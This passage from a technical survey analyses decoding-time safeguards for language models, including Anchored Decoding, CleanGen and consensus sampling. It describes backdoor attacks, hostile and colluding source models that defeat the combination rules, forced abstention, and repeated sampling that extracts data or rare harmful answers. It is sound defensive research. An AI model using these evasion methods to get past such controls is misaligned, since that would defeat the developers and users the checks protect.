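where $\Delta$ measures how far one distribution lies from another. The stricter of their two main choices is the maximum divergence, which depends on the single output whose probability $p$ raises by the largest factor:

$$D_{\max}(p\,\|\,q)=\max_y \ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If this is at most $K$ nats, no output is more than $e^K$ times as likely under $p$ as under the anchor $q$. A bad event $E$, such as copying a passage or recommending a dangerous dose, is a set of outputs. Adding up their probabilities gives

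$$p(E\mid x)\le e^{K}\,q(E\mid x).$$

Vyas and colleagues measure the budget in bits, so their factor is $2^k$.

This bound is very strong for copying. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and the anchor, which has never seen it, gives each one a probability of 5%. The anchor then gives the whole passage a probability of about $e^{-600}$. A budget of 20 nats raises this to at most $e^{-580}$, which is still effectively zero. But if the anchor gives bad advice in 1% of its answers, a budget of 3 nats allows a rate of up to 20%, and above 4.6 nats the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the rate.

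The other main choice is the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the outputs of $p$ instead of taking the largest. Some outputs can then far exceed the budget if the rest stay under it. To get a similar bound on events, Vyas and colleagues have to assume that the log-ratio is rarely far from its average. Without that assumption, a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole answer would allow the 200-token passage in about 3.4% of answers.

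### Splitting the data between two models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, the model that wasn't trained on it is safe. They combine the two models with either the minimum rule or the geometric mean. Three years later, Narang and colleagues applied the minimum rule to untrusted data suppliers.

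For the minimum rule they prove that

$$p(E\mid x)\le\frac{\mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x)}{1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two models' distributions for the prompt. In their example, each model outputs its own memorised work half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution the two share. Neither work has any probability under the other model, so the combined model never copies either one.

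The denominator is the same sum of raw scores that a hostile source exploited under the minimum rule, and it causes the same problem here. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, constructs a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user enters that description, the model trained on the work outputs the work with probability 1, so every other output gets a raw score of zero. The other model gives the work a tiny but nonzero probability, and renormalisation raises the work's final probability to 1. The bound still holds, but only because the two models' distributions are so far apart that it allows almost anything.

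Splitting the training data rarely produces a safe model for a behaviour the base model already has. A novel can be confined to one half of a dataset, but bad medical advice, flattery and deception occur throughout the web, so a model trained on either half would learn them.

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, improved on the geometric mean with a rule called CP-Fuse. The geometric mean, applied one token at a time with equal weights, ignores which model has had more influence on the text so far. If one model has memorised a passage and gives every next word a very high probability, it can keep determining the output. CP-Fuse adjusts the weights at each step to minimise the larger of the divergences from the two models, counting the text so far. When one model has assigned that text a much higher probability than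 the other has, the rule shifts weight to the other, either until the two models' log-probabilities for the text are equal in expectation or until it follows the other model alone.

To test this, Abad and colleagues trained each model for 50 epochs on one half of a dataset, 3,000 examples, so that it would memorise them. On Python tasks, in the worst 5% of cases, the longest verbatim matches averaged about 1,400 characters or more with the half a model was trained on, and fewer than 50 with the other half. CP-Fuse reduced copying by a factor of more than 25. It relies on the large gap between the halves. But if two models inherit a behaviour from the same base and both give it a probability of 0.30, neither dominates, and CP-Fuse leaves it at 0.30.

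### Objections to near access-freeness as a copyright standard

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that definitions of this kind are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. They are too strict because limiting a work's influence on the output also limits lawful uses, such as drawing on its ideas and facts or, in some circumstances, its wording, as in parody or short quotation. They are too lenient because a model that was never trained on a novel may still reproduce its protected wording after training on a long adaptation of it.

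One possible answer is a safe model that was trained on the work but uses only its unprotected ideas. But Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove that if a work influences its own safe model, it must also influence the safe models for all the other works.

Vyas and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They leave fair use aside, state that their method cannot guarantee against infringement in all settings, and treat whether courts would accept it as an open question. To deal with adaptations, they suggest grouping related works and leaving out the whole group. Cohen agrees that mathematics cannot replace copyright law but calls the supposed attempt to do so a straw man. In his view, a formal condition only has to be sufficient, so it can be too strict at first and improved later, but it fails at its purpose if it is too lenient.

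Cohen is more critical of the legal reasoning behind the definition. He reports and accepts an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that people who copy a work cannot defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. If the output closely resembles a work in the training data, the user had access to that work through the model, and comparing the model with one that had no access does not change that. Any protection the definition offers comes from making such outputs rare.

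Cohen's other objection is mathematical and matters well beyond copyright. The guarantee covers only a single prompt, but a user can send many. He constructs a model that meets the definition for an arbitrarily small $k$ but lets a user recover the entire training set. With $k=0.1$ bits, for example, the model can answer "1" with a probability of about 0.54 or 0.46, depending on one bit of the training data. The user can work out that bit by asking often enough, then do the same for each of the others.

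Simply trying many times also makes rare behaviours easy to obtain. If an unwanted answer has a probability of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Cohen discusses an attack of this kind on image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. Repeated attempts raised the chance of obtaining a copy of an image from 0.40% to 13.64% with the image's original caption as the prompt, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with prompts optimised for the purpose. Cohen notes that the defence they attacked differed somewhat from the published algorithm.

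Cohen's own alternative compares what a user produces over a whole session with what the same user would have produced with a model that had no access to the protected work. It protects users who would rarely copy under those conditions, but not those who ask for a copy. He proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, meets this standard if no protected work has influenced more than one item in the dataset. That condition is plausible for a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of items, but Cohen considers it hopeless for pre-training.

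### Anchored Decoding

With Anchored Decoding, a developer can choose the trade-off between the anchor and the capable model. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, start with a capable model $p_r$, trained on data that may include protected works, and an anchor $p_s$, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the rule looks for the distribution closest to the capable model that stays within a budget $k_t$ of the anchor:

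$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_s)\le k_t.$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a price $\lambda$. Up to a constant, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_r)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_s)$ equals $1+\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $p$ to a weighted geometric mean of the two models. That mean is therefore the solution:

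$$p(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_s(v)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\,p_r(v)^{1/(1+\lambda)}.$$

It has the same form as the average that arises when a student must stay close to several source models, except that the weights depend on the budget. If the capable model is within the budget, $\lambda$ is zero and the rule uses that model unchanged. As the budget shrinks, the weight moves to the anchor. The software finds $\lambda$ numerically at each step.

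The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A developer can therefore set a total budget $K$ for an answer of up to $T$ tokens and allow $k=K/T$ per token. A fixed allowance is wasteful, because the two models agree on many tokens and leave most of it unspent. He and colleagues let the rule save what is left over. If $a_i$ is the amount spent at token $i$ and $\delta$ is a deduction explained below, the budget at token $t$, counting from zero, is

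$$k_t=\max\Bigl(0,\ (t+1)k-\sum_{i<t}a_i-\delta\Bigr).$$

The deduction, called the "prefix debt", depends on the prompt. The opening line of a famous novel is more likely to trigger copying than a general request, and the capable model usually assigns such a line a much higher probability than the anchor does. For each token of the prompt, the software computes the log-ratio of the capable model's probability to the anchor's. It then averages the five largest values, counting negative ones as zero.

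Suppose the allowance is 0.5 nats per token and the prefix debt is 1.2 nats. The first two tokens have a budget of zero and come from the anchor alone. The third has a budget of 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 nats. If it uses only 0.1 nats, the fourth has 2.0 − 0.1 − 1.2 = 0.7 nats.

He and colleagues tested six pairs, matching each of three capable models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with each of two anchors, Comma 7B and TinyComma 1.8B. They trained TinyComma themselves so that it would divide text into the same tokens as Llama 3.1. For the five pairs whose tokens did not match, they ran the rule on bytes, the smaller units that make up each character.

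To measure copying, they gave the models excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and scored the continuations with six measures of overlap with the original. They then calculated how much of the gap between the capable model and the anchor each method closed, from 0% (as much copying as the capable model) to 100% (as little as the anchor). To measure usefulness, they had a judge model rate the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5, and used a fact-checking procedure to measure what share of the claims in generated biographies search results supported.

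Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of the copying gap while keeping fluency and factuality near the original level. He and colleagues chose 75% as the threshold for "high protection", so it isn't a limit of the method. A budget of zero closes the whole gap, but the anchor then generates all the text. The table gives the best scores for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 among settings that met the threshold. RCAD lowers the probabilities of words that a retrieved copy of the protected text makes more likely, and TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the smaller model.

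| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Generation time relative to Llama 3.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | – |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3 |
| RCAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 |

Anchored Decoding also had the best scores for the other five pairs. The comparison is unfair to CP-Fuse, which is designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data but here balanced a strong model against a very weak one. The low overhead depends on using a small anchor, which adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic for each token.

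The experiments also show why the budget works against copying. Llama 3.1 diverged more from TinyComma when continuing passages from protected novels than when continuing recent amateur stories or writing biographies, especially in the most extreme cases. Copying also tended to begin early in the answer, where the prefix debt has the most effect. Removing either the debt or the saving of unspent budget made the trade-off worse.

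Other behaviours may not follow this pattern. A medical answer can begin with several harmless sentences, on which the two models agree, before it gives a dangerous dose. By then, enough unused budget may have built up for the rule to follow the capable model completely. A request in the user's own words would probably also cause little prefix debt, since neither model has memorised it.

### What a budget allows

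Suppose the capable model begins a bad answer with probability 0.30, the anchor does so with probability 0.01, and they agree on everything else. The capable model is then 0.78 nats from the anchor. The table shows how often Anchored Decoding would begin the bad answer at different budgets for that token.

| Budget (nats) | Probability of the bad opening |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
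| 1 | 0.30 |

With a zero budget, the behaviour occurs at the anchor's rate, so a developer who needs it to disappear needs an anchor that never shows it. At 1 nat the constraint has no effect, because the capable model is already within it. If the capable model showed the behaviour more often, the rate could go higher still. With a KL budget of 1 nat, an event of probability 0.01 under the anchor can reach about 0.36, whereas a maximum-divergence budget of 1 nat would limit it to 0.027.

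He and colleagues also derive a version of their method that uses the maximum divergence. In their tests, this version had a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factuality. Its stricter guarantee seems worth the worse factuality trade-off when the anchor shows the behaviour at a low but nonzero rate, provided the budget is small.

Their main experiments allowed 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, for a total budget of 20 to 4,000 nats. Even the smallest budget is far too large to guarantee anything about a common behaviour. If the anchor gives an event probability $q$, making it certain takes $-\ln q$ nats, which is only 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. But for a long memorised passage, the per-token limits add up to strong protection. With 0.1 nats per token, a token that the anchor gives 5% can rise only to about 17%, and reproducing the passage requires 200 such tokens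 in a row.

### The cost of removing a behaviour

The same measure shows how little a rule has to move from the base model to remove something. Let the base model $p_0$ show a behaviour with probability $p_0(E)$. The closest distribution that never shows it sets those outputs to zero and scales up all the others equally, by $1/(1-p_0(E))$. Every remaining output then has the same log-ratio to the base, so the divergence is

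$$-\ln\bigl(1-p_0(E)\bigr).$$

This is the cost in both KL and maximum divergence, and no other distribution that excludes the behaviour has a lower one.

| Probability under the base model | Cost of removing it (nats) | Cost of making it certain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Removing a behaviour that appears in 30% of answers uses about 0.36 nats of the budget for the whole answer. Staying close to the base model therefore does not prevent removal, even with a tight budget. However, the budget contains no information about which outputs to remove.

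In Anchored Decoding, that information has to come from the other model. A developer could use the flawed base as the anchor and replace the capable model with a corrected one. If the correction only removes the behaviour and keeps the other outputs in the same proportions to one another, a budget of 0.36 nats allows the full correction. The base-relative minimum would discard the same correction if even one other source kept the behaviour at its base rate.

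But a budget of 0.36 nats is also enough to raise a different behaviour from 1% to about 18%, if the other model has been trained to show it, because the budget limits the size of a change but not its direction. Methods that compare an expert model with an anti-expert get a direction from the difference between the two.

### CleanGen and a flawed reference model

An earlier method, CleanGen, uses the second model as a check on individual tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, designed it against backdoors. They observed that, when the prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model gives the attacker's words a much higher probability than a model without the backdoor does. CleanGen therefore computes a suspicion score for each proposed token $x_t$:

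$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})},$$

where $P$ is the suspect model's probability and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that of the reference model. If the score is at least 20, the software discards the token and everything after it, and the reference model chooses a replacement. The suspect model then continues from there. To save time, it proposes four tokens at once, and the reference model checks them together.

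Li and colleagues tested this against five backdoor attacks on Alpaca and Vicuna models with seven billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They made the reference model by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
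| Inserting code | 45% | 0% |
| Promoting a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Chat backdoor, several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Chat backdoor, one turn | 77% | 3% |

Scores on a general test of helpfulness hardly changed. Generating a token took 1.3 times as long on average, and on harmless requests the reference model replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens. Fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean data worked about as well against brand promotion but left the multi-turn chat backdoor with a 76% success rate.

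These are good results for introduced behaviours, but the threshold makes CleanGen a poor fit for existing ones. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the score can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. In the running example, the hostile model gave the unwanted token a probability of 0.98 and the honest one gave it 0.05. The score is 19.6, so CleanGen would keep the token. If the reference model had kept the base probability of 0.30, the score would be only 3.3.

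The rule can also be read as a loose limit on divergence from the reference model. If the software sampled from both models, no token could become more than 21 times as likely as under the reference model. The suspect model's accepted tokens contribute up to 20 times the reference probability, and replacements contribute up to 1 times more. This limits divergence to about 3 nats per token, which leaves ample room for a behaviour that the reference model sometimes shows.

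If the reference model has the same fault, both models give the bad token a high probability, so the score is close to 1 and the token does not look suspicious. Even if CleanGen rejected the token, the reference model could choose it again. Li and colleagues therefore require that the same attacker has not compromised both models. They allow the reference model to have a different backdoor, and report that CleanGen remains effective in that case. This makes sense, since the two models would rarely favour the same unusual words.

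The two models could realistically share a fault, because they must use the same token vocabulary and the easiest way to ensure this is to take both from the same family. If an attacker poisoned the family's pre-training data, both models may contain the backdoor, and the decoding rule would then let it through. The same applies to a shared flaw that arose without an attacker, such as a habit of agreeing with users.

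### Choosing an anchor without the behaviour

To avoid reproducing copyrighted text, developers can choose an anchor by its training data. Vyas and colleagues suggest a model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset, or one trained only on text older than the work in question. Neither kind of training data would exclude deception or bad medical advice. Openly licensed text contains both, and TinyComma and Comma 7B are purely pre-trained and have not been taught to refuse, so they may be bad anchors for advice even if they are safe for copyright.

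He and colleagues propose their method for other uses, such as enforcing a safety policy, with a reference model chosen to suit each use. To suppress a behaviour the base model already has, the developer would have to measure how often a candidate anchor shows it, on the same prompts used for the base model. A suitable candidate may be hard to find. Even the least deceptive model that Domingues and colleagues tested would leave nearly half the answers deceptive if it were used as an anchor with a budget of zero.

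A trusted model from another developer, with a different starting point and different data, is less likely to share a particular flaw. Using one also reduces the risk from subliminal learning, which did not carry over between models with different starting points. The byte-level version of Anchored Decoding makes such pairings possible because the two models don't need to use the same tokens. But developers train on much of the same web text, so only a test on the relevant prompts can show whether the models' flaws differ.

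The anchor must also be competent at the task. Only 9% of the biographical claims TinyComma made on its own were supported. When the capable model has learned a fact that the anchor has not, their probabilities differ just as they do when one has memorised a novel, and the rule uses its budget on both. A small anchor trained to refuse dangerous requests might reduce bad medical advice but also remove correct details about doses and symptoms. The developer could use the anchor only for medical questions, or have the system decline to answer when the two models' probabilities differ too much.

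An attacker who writes the prompt can also try to undermine the safe model. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that contains a protected text and asks the model to print it. The safe model complies, so the other model may comply too without breaking the bound. They find this acceptable for copyright, because the user supplied the text. But if a role-play prompt makes the safe model give dangerous instructions, the bound also allows the other model to give them, and the user may obtain something they did not already have.

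## Abstaining instead of falling back

Sometimes no suitable anchor exists, and the base model shows the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. The software can then return nothing when the models disagree. Kalai and colleagues build this option, called abstention, into consensus sampling, which compares complete responses instead of single tokens. They designed it for harms that nobody can find by reading the output, such as a message hidden in ordinary text or a deliberate weakness in code. The method requires several models and the probability each assigns to any given response, but no definition of harm.

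### How consensus sampling works

The developer has $k$ models and chooses $s$, the number of models to assume safe, and $R$, the maximum number of attempts. For each request, the software proceeds as follows.

1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and has it write a complete response $y$.
2. It computes the probability that each model assigns to $y$ and sorts these from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$.
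3. It accepts $y$ with probability

$$a(y)=\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{(i)}(y)},$$

 which is the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the mean of all $k$.
4. If it rejects $y$, it starts again with a new draw. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

An attempt draws $y$ with probability equal to the mean of all $k$ probabilities, which cancels the denominator. It therefore returns $y$ with probability equal to the mean of the $s$ lowest. Summing over all responses gives $Z$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the software abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$.

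### Two models and three responses

Suppose the three tokens of the running example are complete responses instead. The example uses $s=1$ because, with two models, setting $s=2$ would make the numerator and denominator equal, and every response would be accepted.

| | Unwanted | Good | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected model | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Model that still behaves like the base | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
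| Chance of drawing the response | 0.175 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| Chance of accepting it once drawn | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Chance that one attempt returns it | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The last row sums to 0.75, so if the developer allows only one attempt, a quarter of requests get no response and 5% get the unwanted one. With five attempts, the software almost never abstains, and the unwanted response rises to 6.7%, the same as under the minimum rule after renormalisation. More attempts therefore bring consensus sampling closer to a renormalised minimum over whole responses.

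Now suppose that neither model has learned to avoid the unwanted response, so both assign it 0.30. If they also agree on the other two responses, the software accepts every response it draws, so it never abstains and 30% of users get the unwanted one. The same happens with any number of models and any $s$, because equal probabilities make $a(y)$ equal to 1. The software therefore doesn't suppress a behaviour that all source models inherit from their base, including a backdoor planted there.

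Kalai and colleagues showed the same effect in an experiment without language models. They drew strings of 64 random bits from two safe sources and from a third source that hid a secret in its strings. A one-bit secret appears by chance in about half of all strings, so consensus sampling did little to suppress it. A 16-bit secret appears by chance in only about one in 65,000 strings, and the method suppressed it strongly.

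Abstention helps only if at least one model makes the unwanted response unlikely, and a single such model helps less when $s$ is larger. If one of four models assigns the response a probability of 0.05 and the others assign it 0.30, a single attempt returns it 5% of the time with $s=1$ but 22% with $s=3$.

Comparing whole responses does help when source models avoid an unwanted answer at different steps. The base-relative minimum failed in an earlier example of this kind, where the two models assigned the complete answer probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06. One attempt of consensus sampling with $s=1$ returns that answer only 6% of the time, the smaller of the two probabilities.

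### The risk guarantee

Let $U$ be any set of unsafe responses, and let $p_{(i)}(U)$ be the $i$-th lowest probability that any model gives to producing one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every fixed prompt

$$\Pr[\text{the software returns a response in } U]\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U).$$

The risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The other $k-s$ models may behave in any way, and nobody has to know which they are. This part of the guarantee doesn't require a safe majority or any overlap between the safe models.

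Kalai and colleagues show that the procedure gives the same results as drawing $R$ responses from the average of the safe models and letting the remaining models influence only which of these, if any, the user receives. The factor $R$ arises because the user can get an unsafe response only if at least one of those $R$ draws is unsafe.

Twenty attempts make little difference for a secret message that a safe model would write once in a billion responses, but they matter a great deal for an existing behaviour. The next table pairs the corrected model with the hostile model from the earlier renormalisation attack, which assigns probability 0.98 to the unwanted response and 0.01 to each alternative.

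| Attempts allowed | Unwanted response | No answer | Guaranteed limit on the unwanted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

With one attempt, the attack yields only abstentions, because nothing renormalises the scores. More than half of users get the unwanted response when 20 attempts are allowed, and the guarantee then rules nothing out. A developer whose safest models still show a behaviour in 5% of answers can allow only a few attempts.

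A separate theorem limits how often the software abstains, and it does require a safe majority, $s>k/2$. It also requires overlap, which for a group of models is the sum over all responses of the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Let $\Delta$ be the largest overlap among any $k-s+1$ of the safe models. Then

$$\Pr[\text{no answer}]\le\Bigl(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\Bigr)^R.$$

If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$, or about 12% after $R = 20$ attempts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other rule that abstains no more often has, in the worst case, a risk that is a larger multiple of the average risk of some group of $s$ models.

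Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in images that looked equally ordinary. With $s=2$, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. The conditions were easy, though, because the two ordinary sources used the same distribution, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave zero probability to every image but its own. Kalai and colleagues present the test as a sanity check.

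### How often it answers

Separately trained language models usually overlap far less. Suppose one model uses British spelling for 90% of the words where it has a choice and another for 10%. If each choice is independent, their overlap falls from 20% for a text with one such word to 1.7% with five and 0.2% with ten. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to keep to the convention a text already follows. If both models did so perfectly, the overlap would stay at 20% at any length. Kalai and colleagues still describe low overlap in long responses as a central limitation.

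The medical tests by Narang and colleagues show how severe abstention can be. The researchers allowed 20 attempts per request and, in most runs, assumed only one safe model.

| Source models | Safe models assumed ($s$) | Medical requests answered | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bad, one good | 1 | 89 of 320 | 2 |
| One bad, three good | 1 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| Two bad, two good | 1 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
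| Three bad, one good | 1 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| One bad, three good | 3 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

On request classification, where the output is short and has a fixed format, the four-model groups with $s=1$ answered 321 to 326 of 360 requests. They classified about 88% of those correctly, roughly as well as the token-level rules. Their accuracy was 78% to 80% if unanswered requests count as errors. In the test where one source had learned to write "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the software abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 attempts at each. The two sources also used different prefixes, so hardly any complete answer from one was plausible under the other. A token-level rule can drop a prefix and keep the rest of the answer, but consensus sampling can only choose among complete responses from the models.

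Allowing more attempts would raise coverage but weaken the guarantee. In the six-model test, 28% of medical requests were answered within 20 attempts. If every request had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 1.6% per attempt, and answering 80% of requests would take about 100 attempts and make the risk bound five times looser. In practice, it would probably take more attempts and loosen the bound further, because some prompts must be much harder than others.

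Assuming that three models are safe raised coverage from 2 to 78 of 80 because it made the condition for accepting a response much weaker. The three lowest of four probabilities include the second-highest, so a response can pass when only two models give it a high probability. This setting is dangerous if two of the four models are hostile. In the running example, a single attempt then returns the unwanted response 36% of the time, compared with 5% when only one is hostile. Narang and colleagues used $s=3$ only for the group in which three models were in fact safe, which a developer would not normally know.

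Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap, such as training the models to stay close to a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide messages in its output. They also note that models built by different groups with different methods are more likely to fail independently. Overlap and independence conflict when the concern is a behaviour the base model already has, because source models that share a base overlap more but also share its faults.

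### Return to base, renormalise or give no answer

If a, b and c in the introduction's example of complete disagreement are whole responses, the three ways of handling disagreement compare as follows.

| Outcome | a | b | c | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Renormalise the overlap | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Abstain after one attempt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
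| Abstain after 20 attempts | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Abstaining after one attempt produces the unwanted response least often, whichever response that is, but 87% of users get no answer. The two rules that answer everyone have the same weaknesses as they did with single tokens. Falling back to the base model leaves the rate of c at 0.60, and renormalising raises the rate of b.

The choice between abstaining and returning to the base depends on the base rate. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a bad answer does harm $h$. If the base model gives bad answers at a rate $p$, falling back to it is better on average when

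$$p<\frac{1}{1+h}.$$

If a bad answer does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, abstaining is better than falling back when more than 10% of the base model's answers are bad. In the six-model test, the base model gave bad medical advice in about 1% of its answers, so falling back to it would be better. For deception, the lowest base rate that Domingues and colleagues measured was 46%, so abstaining would be much better.

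A developer could send the requests that consensus sampling leaves unanswered to the base model. At the coverage in the six-model test, the base model would answer 72% of requests. If it showed a behaviour 30% of the time on those requests, the behaviour would appear in about 22% of all answers, even if consensus sampling removed it from the rest.

### Why an abstention is not a safe answer

Narang and colleagues count an abstention as neither a bad answer nor a safe one, and they report coverage separately. Otherwise a system that never answered would have a perfect safety score. Zero bad answers out of 80 requests is weak evidence of safety when the system answered only two. Even if half of its possible answers were bad, both would be harmless a quarter of the time. In the six-model test, 2 of the 89 answers (2.2%) were bad, compared with 1.6% for the base-relative minimum, which answered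 all 320 requests. These counts are too small to rank the two methods.

The answered requests are also a selected group, because the software is most likely to answer when the models agree. The rate of bad answers among them is therefore weak evidence of what the models would have written for the other requests.

An abstention gives the user no answer, whereas a refusal is text written by the model and can include advice, such as to call an ambulance for chest pain. A person who gets no answer may turn to a system with weaker safeguards or send the request again. Resending has the same effect as raising $R$, the limit on attempts. If the limit is 20, sending the request ten times allows up to 200 attempts, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

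### Forced abstention

A hostile source can use abstention to make the system useless. Kalai and colleagues note that with $s=1$ the risk guarantee still holds, but an adversary can force the software to abstain. A single model can do this by assigning almost no probability to anything the others would write, because the lowest probability for every response is then close to zero. The attacker could limit this to one subject, such as questions about a competitor's product, and to the developer it would look like ordinary disagreement. When the base model already has a harmful behaviour, this attack is less dangerous than blocking the behaviour's removal under the base-relative minimum, because the user gets no answer instead of the base model's bad one.

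The attack is limited when a majority of the models are safe. If three of four models are honest and identical, $s=3$, and the hostile model gives zero probability to all their responses, each sampling attempt still returns a response two thirds of the time. This protection disappears if the honest models' distributions barely overlap.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. The paper argues that abstention is unacceptable for ordinary work such as mathematics, diagnosis and programming. It also considers hostile models that collude by giving safe responses very low probabilities, which makes the software accept unsafe ones relatively more often.

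The new algorithm makes the same $R$ attempts but keeps every rejected response and its acceptance probability. If all attempts fail, it enters a "trace phase", where it selects up to $s$ rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each selected response, it adds up the $n-s$ highest probabilities that the $n$ models assign to it, then returns the response with the largest total.

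The paper's bound on the risk is

$$R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\rho(U),$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the trace phase returns an unsafe response. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe and that $Z$ is above zero. It then treats the second term as negligible for large $R$. But a positive $Z$ is not enough for that. If $Z$ is 0.001 and $R$ is 20, the trace phase decides 98% of answers, and the bound depends almost entirely on $\rho(U)$, which the paper does not limit.

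The trace phase can also favour the attacker. With two copies of the corrected model, one hostile model, $s=2$ and two attempts, original consensus sampling returns the unwanted response 7% of the time and abstains 22% of the time. In the trace phase, the highest probability that any model gives the unwanted response is 0.98, compared with 0.75 for the good one, so the unwanted response is chosen whenever it is among the rejected ones. This happens in 89% of abstentions and raises the overall rate of the unwanted response from 7% to 27%.

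*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* experimented with simulated groups of models. It took the safe distributions from three Qwen models' outputs on two sets of harmful requests, then perturbed these to make the unsafe ones. Its "safe rate" is the share of requests for which the final response came from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The table's shares from unsafe models are calculated by subtraction.

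| Condition | Original: safe model | Original: no answer | Original: unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Reliable version: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority unsafe | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Collusion | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

On average the safe rate rose from 12.6% to 77.4%, which the paper describes as a fivefold improvement in safety. Much of the gain comes from answering requests that the original method left unanswered. The reliable version also returned responses from unsafe models about twice as often as the original. Under collusion, however, the original method was much worse on the requests it answered, with more than nine in ten of its answers coming from unsafe models. The original's high abstention rates also undermine the claim that the trace phase is negligible,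 because the reliable version enters that phase exactly when the original would abstain.

The measure records only which model wrote a response, so a harmful answer that every model would give counts as safe if a safe model wrote it. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about behaviours the base model already has.

A variant uses feedback to learn which models to exclude. When a later evaluation finds a response unsafe, the variant identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model for similar requests. In the simulations, it identified unsafe models correctly about 90% of the time. It assumes that models cannot later deny or alter the probabilities they reported, or impersonate one another, and the paper suggests enforcing this with tools such as a blockchain. It also needs someone to judge which responses are unsafe, which the original method was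 designed to avoid. If all the models inherited the behaviour from the same base, the models that remain after excluding the worst will still show it.

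## Rules that push away from a named behaviour

Consensus rules and consensus sampling use no description of the unwanted behaviour, so they cannot distinguish the base model's bad habits from its good ones. A developer who has already observed a bad habit can supply this information as a model trained to avoid the behaviour, a model trained to show it, or a detector for it. A decoding rule can then target the behaviour and push its rate below the base model's.

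### Going past the aligned model

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) requires only a base model and an aligned version of it, meaning one trained further on human preferences. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, designed it to vary the strength of alignment without repeating the training. If the base model gives a token probability $p_0(v)$ and the aligned model gives it $p_1(v)$, the rule outputs

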